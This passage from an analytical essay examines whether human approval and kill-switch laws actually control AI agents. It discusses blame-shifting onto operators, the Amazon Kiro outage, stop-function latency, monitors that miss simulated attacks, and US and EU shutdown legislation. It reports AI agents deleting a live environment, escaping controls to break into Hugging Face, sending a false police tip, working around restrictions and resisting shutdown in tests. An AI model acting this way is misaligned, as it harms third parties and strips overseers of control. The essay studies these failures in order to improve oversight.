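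This makes the experiment more relevant to AI agents than to welfare offices, because the same person often decides whether to adopt an agent and then supervises it. Stronger evidence about governments would come from tracking many agencies before and after an oversight rule took effect, and comparing how much they tested their systems and how often they dropped one. Until someone does that, the claim that reviewers cause weaker scrutiny is plausible and supported by good examples, but much less certain than the finding that reviewers miss errors.

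### Who takes the blame

Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb blame so that the technology still looks sound, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

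The operators' mistake made the accident much worse, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

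Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard. An AI agent's user may be in a weaker position than those technicians. If the user clicked "allow", the log will record that a person approved the harmful action, and anyone looking for someone to blame can find that record within minutes.

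Elish also discusses self-driving cars, which, like AI agents, act unless someone stops them. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver was looking down shortly before the crash. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, but didn't rule out charges against the driver.

Federal investigators reported two months later that the car's software had failed to recognize the pedestrian as a person. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, whenever its software was driving. The driver could also have prevented the death by watching the road, but Uber had given a person the job of watching a car that usually needed no help, which people are known to do badly. Yet when Elish wrote, it was the driver who faced possible charges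 of vehicular manslaughter.

These cases could be unrepresentative, since Elish chose them to illustrate an idea. Experiments are more systematic, and their results are more favorable to users. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had people read about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts after a user asks it to make money. When the AI had chosen to hack on its own, people rated its blame at 74 out of 100 on average and the user's at 50. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, the averages were 87 for the user and 47 for the AI.

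A permission prompt falls between these two stories, because the agent proposes the harmful method but the user authorises it. If clicking "allow" makes people see the method as the user's choice, they could blame the user more, with ratings rising from about 50 towards 87, even if the user didn't understand the request. The experiment didn't include an approval step, so this is a guess, but researchers could test it by adding one to the story.

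Blaming the AI also doesn't settle who pays, because an AI system can't be a defendant or compensate anyone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about accidents involving generative AI and to divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI. About 36% put some of the fault on the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI couldn't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the blame again.

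In between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how Nguyen and colleagues calculated the movement, not all of that blame moved to the company, and some went to the user or the victim. Even a small shift to the victim can be costly. In most American states, someone found 1% at fault for their own $100,000 loss could still recover $99,000, but under a stricter rule called contributory negligence they would get nothing.

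The experiment supports part of Elish's account, because blame that people first assign to a machine often shifts to individuals. But it didn't compare users who had approved an action with users who hadn't, so it can't show that a human approval step makes the problem worse. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that blame depends on who appears in the story. When the story included the AI's developer, people saw the user as less of a cause. News reports that describe only an agent and the person who ran it may therefore make that person look more responsible.

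### When the approver is the customer

Elish's idea fits a freelance developer who uses a coding agent much less well than it fits a plant operator or an Uber safety driver. The developer chose the agent, gets the work done sooner and may be the only one to suffer if the agent deletes the project, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island hadn't designed their control room. If the developer switched off the permission prompts to save time, holding them partly responsible doesn't shift blame onto someone powerless.

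The vendor still decides what an approval prompt displays and which approval mode is the default. It can also measure how often thousands of users miss a dangerous request, while each user sees only their own sessions. If the vendor asks users to approve running setup.py without showing them what is in the file, they have to decide without the information they need.

Companies also often tell users that checking is their job. Mitchell and colleagues cite chatbots that warn users about mistakes and advise them to check important information, as well as guidelines and messages that tell people to "audit", "review" or "double-check" a system's output. Agents go further by asking for approval while they work. Anthropic tells Claude Code's users that its automated check does not replace their own review of sensitive operations.

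These warnings are accurate, and users would be worse off without them. But writing a warning takes the vendor almost no effort, while following it properly could take the user hours. Mitchell and colleagues think that supervision should be a joint effort, but that in practice it falls almost entirely on users, who have virtually none of the tools they would need. The claim about tools is too strong for coding agents, which often let people approve plans, compare changes and restore files. It is more accurate for agents that send messages or payments, because a user who spots a mistake afterwards may not be able to undo it.

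The case for blaming the customer also weakens when the person using the agent didn't choose it. An employee may have to use whatever tool the company bought, and be expected to work faster because of it. And when a small business's agent leaks its clients' records, the clients never chose the agent or saw an approval prompt. The owner's click on "allow" explains how the leak happened, but not why one click was enough to cause it.

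### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour outage that involved its own coding agent, Kiro. The *Financial Times* reported it in February 2026 under the headline *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

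Amazon disputes the newspaper's interpretation. In a public statement, it blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. The outage affected one service, used by customers to track their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and the company said it had received no customer inquiries about it. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon says that report is entirely false.

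According to Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake*, Kiro normally needed two people to sign off before it could put changes into effect. But it was working with its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than intended. So the rule didn't stop the agent, and nobody seems to have mistakenly approved its plan to delete the environment. Anyone at Amazon who felt safe because of the rule would have had false comfort, however attentive the two approvers were.

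Several people could have prevented the outage. The engineers could have watched what Kiro was doing, and whoever set up its access could have restricted it. Managers could have required a second person to review any change to a live system, regardless of the tool's permissions. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the outage. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

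Amazon has a reasonable point about access. An agent that couldn't delete the environment would have done no damage, and a careless engineer with the same permissions could have deleted it too. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error but didn't. That doesn't refute Amazon's point about permissions, but it shows why "not AI" is misleading, since the outage needed both an agent that chose to delete the environment and permissions that let it.

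"User error" is also misleading because the user worked for Amazon, which built the agent and made the rules about access. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that managers had set a goal of 80% weekly use for the coding tool and were tracking how many staff adopted it. Amazon responded with a new rule for the organisation, which suggests that it didn't see the problem as one engineer's carelessness.

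This is a milder shift of blame than in Detroit, where the police department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer after the false facial recognition match. Amazon's statement names nobody and mentions no punishment. But it protects the technology's reputation by shifting blame to an unnamed operator, which is close to what Elish describes. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation based on access controls.

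### When it is fair to hold a person responsible

Organisations still have reason to name people who answer for what a machine does, because a machine can't be punished or pay compensation. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, but she objects to blaming people who had little control. Naming a responsible person is legitimate if that person has the authority to stop the system, enough information to know when to stop it, and enough time to act.

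Aviation shows why all three matter. American rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and… the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. Pilots are highly trained and can take over from the autopilot, and Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer. But authority wasn't enough for the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

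Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed over control. One of the pilots mistakenly pulled the nose up instead of pushing it down, which stalled the plane. The pilots had about four minutes to correct the mistake. The plane eventually tilted so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot then lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the airspeed sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

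Someone answering an agent's permission prompts usually has the authority to refuse but often lacks the information to decide well, because the prompt doesn't show what a script will do or how the request fits with earlier steps. They may also lack the time if dozens of other prompts are waiting. The person who decides which accounts and files the agent can reach is usually much better placed, because they can decide once, before the agent starts, when nobody is waiting for an answer. In the Kiro case, this would direct attention to how the agent got such broad permissions and to the managers who could have required a second check.

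Blaming the right person can also do some good. A manager who will be held responsible for an agent's access has a reason to limit it, but has no reason to change anything if the employee who approved the fifty-first prompt of the day is disciplined instead. Green is right that blame can shift unfairly even when reviewers are good at their job, because a reviewer who catches 95% of dangerous actions can still take all the blame for one that gets through. An organisation could reduce that risk by recording, before anything goes wrong, who chose the agent, who set its permissions and how many actions each reviewer had to judge.

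## What follows for laws that require a way to shut AI down?

Most of the evidence against human oversight seems not to apply to laws that require a way to shut AI down, because it comes from people judging one output after another. Somebody in charge of a stop function may make only one decision a year, and doesn't have to read every action to make it, whereas somebody who answers permission prompts may make hundreds of decisions a day.

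Laws that require a way to shut AI down only partly escape the critique, because nobody has a reason to stop an agent until they learn that it is doing harm. Someone must notice the problem, decide that it justifies a stop, halt the system, and then leave whatever the agent was working on in a safe state. A stop button helps only with the halt. Noticing the problem can take much longer than halting the system, and it usually depends on the same kinds of reviewers and automated checks that miss dangerous actions elsewhere.

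### How long it takes to stop an agent

The halt is the easiest stage to quantify. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that takes two actions a second would take 70 more actions in that time.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the delay. A monitor sends the job's identifier to the central system, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests a response from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The software stores recent permissions temporarily, so a cancelled one can still work for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that model output stops if the central system goes down, so an agent couldn't keep running by crashing it. The 35-second limit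 applies to research work, and OpenAI has separate emergency procedures for the services its customers use.

If an agent takes *r* actions a second, the number it takes between its first harmful action and the halt is

*N* = *r* × (*t*ₙ + *t*_d + *t*ₕ),

where the three times are for noticing, deciding and halting. OpenAI has published targets for the first two as well. Under the process in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

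| Situation, at two actions a second | Noticing | Deciding | Halting | Actions before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sees the first harmful action and orders a stop at once | None | None | 35 seconds | 70 |
| OpenAI's process, using all the time allowed | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | 7,270 |
| Nobody notices for two months | 60 days | None | 35 seconds | About 10.4 million |

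In the second row, an instant halt would prevent only 70 of the 7,270 actions. In the last row, it would make no practical difference. The second row is also optimistic, because the 30 minutes start when monitoring detects the activity, which may be well after the agent started.

A two-month delay has already happened in practice. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic may have spent part of that time investigating, and one false tip is far less serious than ten million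 harmful actions. But no halt, however fast, could have prevented the harm, because the agent did it in a single step. A stop function protects people against harm that builds up, such as when an agent works through a customer database.

Companies are trying to notice incidents sooner. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would be plenty of time for a 35-second halt. But OpenAI made the estimate after the incident, when it knew what the monitoring needed to find, and the next incident may look different.

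Anthropic's test results show how uneven such monitoring can be. Axios describes a test in which a monitor for Claude Opus 4.6 had ten chances to detect each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught eight attacks every time but never caught 20 others. The researchers designed the attacks specially, so ordinary accidents might be easier to spot. Still, a faster halt would not have helped with the 20 attacks the monitor never caught.

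### Who decides to stop

Under OpenAI's rule for serious alerts, a team that can't reach a conclusion within half an hour is supposed to pause the agent. This is an advantage over a permission prompt, where a tired user can let the agent continue by clicking "allow". The team also judges only a small number of alerts, which automated investigators have already examined. This is much closer to the selective review that Turan's model supports than to approving every action.

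Alerts can still cause fatigue if there are enough of them. Suppose agents take ten million actions a day and one in a million sets off a false alarm. The team would get ten false alarms a day, or about 3,650 a year, and perhaps one real emergency in that time. They might start clearing alerts without much thought, like the nurse in Brandwine's comparison, and a half-hour deadline wouldn't help if someone dismissed the real alert in the first minute.

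The person in charge also needs less evidence to justify a stop when stopping is cheaper. Suppose an alert has probability *p* of being real, a stop would prevent harm worth *H* if it is, and stopping costs *C* either way. Stopping is then worthwhile when *p* × *H* > *C*. If a full shutdown would cost $10 million and could prevent $50 million of harm, the person in charge should act once the probability passes 20%. If suspending a single account would prevent the same harm for $10,000, they should act once it passes 0.02%. Waiting until they were sure would be a mistake in both cases.

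The person who must decide may weigh these consequences differently. An employee who shuts down a profitable service because of a false alarm will have to explain the lost revenue the same day, while one who waits can hope that the problem is nothing. If the problem is real, the employee who waited is easy to blame because they had the button. Naming someone to operate a stop function is fair only if the organisation accepts in advance that some stops will be unnecessary.

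Some stops no longer need a human decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check that blocks an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person afterwards if a model aggressively tries to probe or escape a testing environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, which trains its models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

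When such a check works, noticing, deciding and halting take almost no time, and *N* is close to zero. The evidence about tired reviewers doesn't apply, because no reviewer is involved. The check suits conditions that a machine can recognize reliably, like a network connection that shouldn't exist. A false police tip is harder to detect, because agents routinely submit website forms for legitimate reasons.

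### Halting is not the same as safety

Suppose a company's agent is paying 500 employees and somebody stops it after 300. Stopping it prevents more wrong payments but leaves 200 people unpaid. If the company restarts the job from the beginning, it could pay the first 300 twice. The halted system isn't in a safe state until somebody knows which payments went through and can either finish the job or reverse those payments.

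Cutting off the model prevents new requests, but a deletion already in progress may continue, and a program the agent scheduled for later may still run. A proper stop function has to cancel these too, and often revoke the agent's passwords and access rights.

Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. According to Axios, it can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is the vendor's own claim, but blocking credentials is the right idea because it doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation. The Jerusalem Post reports that some models have tried to avoid being shut down in tests, which is another reason to put the controls where the agent can't reach them.

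### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning a safe state. Under Article 14(4)(e), providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", intervene in their operation or interrupt them. The European Commission's *Article 14* refers to "a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure" that brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

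A system that stopped immediately but left the payroll half finished would arguably fail this test, so the duty covers two of the four stages. Other parts of Article 14 deal with monitoring, over-reliance and the power to override an output. The paragraph on stopping sets no time limit, so a provider could comply with a halt that takes 35 seconds or perhaps 35 minutes, depending on what a regulator considers proportionate. The Act also does not define a safe state. That is reasonable, because a safe state for a medical device is very different from one for software that ranks job applicants, but it leaves providers to work out the hardest part of the requirement.

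The duty also applies only to high-risk systems. An agent that sorts job applications could be covered, while one that edits a company's website usually wouldn't be, even if it acts much faster.

The Act has separate rules for companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that these companies must adopt a safety policy like OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was originally voluntary. In that framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the critical risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

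Pausing development is different from shutting down a running system. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Nobody had to react within seconds, and delaying a run that hadn't started didn't disrupt any customers. Such a pause may prevent more harm than any stop button, but it can't stop an agent that is already deleting files.

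### American laws and bills

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" and write down the conditions for doing so. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and the operation of every copy or modified version under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut down their customers' models.

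Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, it could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". His objection was close to the false-assurance critique, but it concerned the models the bill left out, not whether anyone would know when to use the switch. The veto also ended a requirement that developers write down their conditions for a shutdown, which was a real attempt to deal with the deciding stage.

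SB 53, which California adopted a year later, doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. According to TensorFeed, the heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework has to explain how the company would respond to a critical incident, so a company may well choose to include a way to shut a model down.

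New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes no shutdown duty either. It also relies on published safety plans and incident reports, which are due within 72 hours. These laws can help the public learn what went wrong and may encourage companies to look for trouble sooner. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows their practical effect so far. The company published it to explain how its safety practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither state's law is evidence that a frontier model can be shut down.

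A federal bill would go further. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced it in July 2026, with one sponsor from each party. It had not become law by late November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu, newly chosen to chair the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

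Under the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security would require covered companies to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the model down

The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order any of these steps after a "covered incident". These incidents include unintended behaviour by the AI that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. They also include interfering with a lawful shutdown order, hiding something from a monitoring system, and pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended, even if no damage results.

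That last definition is broad. Any agent that misunderstands its instructions could be pursuing an unintended goal, so the Secretary would have a lot of discretion. An order would have to be proportionate. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but it would have to comply in the meantime, and defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when using it is justified. The bill is fairly clear about who can use the power and has a reasonable list of what can be shut off. Its weakness is the conditions for using the power, which are clear for mass casualties but vague for almost everything else.

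The bill also does much more about stopping AI agents than about detecting incidents. A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so the deadline would never start for an incident it didn't notice. In 15 days, an agent taking two actions a second could take another 2.6 million, although the company could stop it without waiting for an order and would have good reasons to. The Secretary could use the emergency power only after determining that an incident "has occurred", but the graduated controls that the department must consider could apply earlier, when there is a credible risk.

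The bill also doesn't require practice shutdowns. It tells the Secretary to verify by audit or inspection that a company has carried out an order, but that is too late to discover that the switch doesn't work. The department could require practice shutdowns when it writes the detailed rules. A useful exercise would test the stages that a demonstration of the switch skips. It would stage a harmless simulated incident without telling the people on duty, and time the whole response from the first bad action to a safe state.

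The bill's exclusion for events in "red-teaming or other structured testing" could matter a great deal, because those events don't count as covered incidents. The exclusion makes sense for a simulated attack in a sealed environment, but Anthropic's models took some of their unintended actions on real websites during evaluations. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exclusion may no longer apply once an agent acts outside that environment, but Congress would do better to say so explicitly.

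### What automated trading got right

Financial firms faced the problem of machine speed long before AI agents. On August 1, 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight, a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still had old, unused code, which the new system accidentally switched on. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of orders to the market and traded nearly 400 million shares.

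Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. At that rate, it would have lost roughly $6 million if it had spotted the problem immediately and taken 35 seconds to halt. Nearly all the damage came from the time people took to understand what was happening.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. The company's main tool for monitoring its risk raised no automatic alarm and depended entirely on people watching it. Staff had full authority to intervene and a strong motive to get it right, but they turned off the wrong software. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the losses worse.

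The market access rule, which American regulators had adopted in 2010, addresses this kind of failure without relying on anyone to react quickly. It requires brokers to have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests an error. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected it to anything that would block orders. The commission fined the company $12 million in its first case under the rule. The rule doesn't require a kill switch, although some exchanges offer one.

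The EU requires both for algorithmic trading firms. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since 2018, says a firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which it calls "kill functionality". Firms must also check orders against limits on price, value and number before the orders reach the market. After a set number of repeated trades, the system has to switch itself off until a designated person turns it back on. Alerts about unusual trading must arrive within five seconds of the event.

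These rules rightly treat the kill function as a backup for when limits and alarms aren't enough. Similar rules for an agent could cap its payments per hour and its deletions per job, and suspend it when it reaches either limit. With a cap of 20 deletions, an agent could do the same amount of damage whether somebody noticed after a minute or a month. The law would then depend less on people noticing problems quickly, and that may be easier to achieve than making them much better at it.

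AI agents differ from trading firms in important ways that limit the comparison. A trading firm's mistakes show up in prices, quantities and exposure, so a regulator can require limits on numbers that every firm already records. An agent can do serious damage by disclosing one confidential document, without exceeding any sensible cap. A firm's orders also must pass through a few gateways to reach an exchange, whereas an agent may use email, a web browser and dozens of company systems.

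Trading software is also less resourceful than an AI agent. It won't retry a rejected order unless somebody has programmed it to. In most of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A limit that stops a malfunctioning trading program might only lead an agent to look for a way around it.

Even in trading, a kill function doesn't undo completed trades. The EU's version cancels orders that nobody has accepted yet. Knight's completed trades left it with several billion dollars' worth of unwanted shares, which it had to sell.

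### Stopping part of a system

A law that offers only a choice between leaving an AI system running and shutting it down makes the decision harder than it needs to be. The Kill Switch Act directs the department to consider measures including slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Slowing an agent from two actions a second to one every ten seconds would cut its hourly actions from 7,200 to 360, while still letting legitimate users get some work done.

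A company can apply partial measures only if it can tell the affected users apart from everyone else. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on that scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide.

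That order concerned who could use the models and wasn't a response to an out-of-control agent. But it showed that the American government could already shut down a frontier model without a kill switch law. It also showed why a requirement to suspend particular accounts is worth having. Small Wars Journal summarized legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over these models and no coherent framework for when to use it. On that view, a well-written shutdown law would partly serve to restrain officials.

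Any kind of stop is more disruptive when services rely on the agent. If a hospital uses one to schedule operations and order supplies, a shutdown during the working day could delay treatment, and managers may reasonably want strong evidence before shutting it down. In the earlier calculation, if a stop would cost $40 million instead of $10 million, the person in charge should wait until the alert is 80% likely to be real. As organisations come to depend on agents, stop functions may become too disruptive to use, even if they still work.

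Both SB 1047 and the Kill Switch Act addressed part of this problem by requiring consideration of the risk to critical infrastructure. But considering that risk in an emergency isn't enough if no alternative exists. The hospital needs a backup system it has tested and staff who can still do the scheduling. After months of letting an agent do it, they may be out of practice, so the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge could also make a system harder to switch off. An earlier version of the same model is a convenient substitute, but it won't help if both versions have the fault.

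The design of the switch involves the same trade-off. OpenAI's system refuses all requests if it fails, which is sensible for research jobs that can wait. In a hospital, that design would turn a fault in the safety system into an outage. A switch is also an attractive target for anyone who wants to cause an outage. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. That scenario is a reason to keep the controls on separate systems with separate passwords, which would also help against human attackers.

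### Copies that nobody can recall

All these stop functions assume that somebody controls the computers running the model. Axios points out that even a company's own model has no single off switch, because it runs across many machines. An open-weight model is much harder to stop, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a copy. The developer can take down its own service but can't shut down those copies.

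SB 1047 accounted for this limit by defining a full shutdown to include only models under the developer's control. The Kill Switch Act mostly does not address the problem. It covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a company that only published weights would probably not be covered. The Secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights when updating the definitions, but no rule could give a developer control over copies on other people's computers.

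The EU's approach covers somewhat more, because Article 14 applies to the whole high-risk system, not just the model inside it. A company that sells hiring software built on an open-weight model has to provide a way to stop that software. But this only works for businesses that follow the law, so it wouldn't stop a criminal group from using the same model to break into bank accounts, which is when people would most want a way to shut it down.

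TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* makes the same objection to government shutdown powers in general, since the capability may already be "out in the wild" when the order arrives. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested building the control into hardware, with AI chips that work only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would stop whatever was running on them. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need strengthening against sophisticated attackers, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate to put it in all of them. The licensing would also give the issuer power over a great deal of ordinary computing.

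Without something of that kind, the last good opportunity to stop an open-weight model is before its developer publishes it. The developer can then decide without time pressure and without having to catch the model while it is causing harm. But it has to predict from tests what thousands of strangers will do with the model, including people who will modify it, and it can't undo the release if the prediction is wrong.
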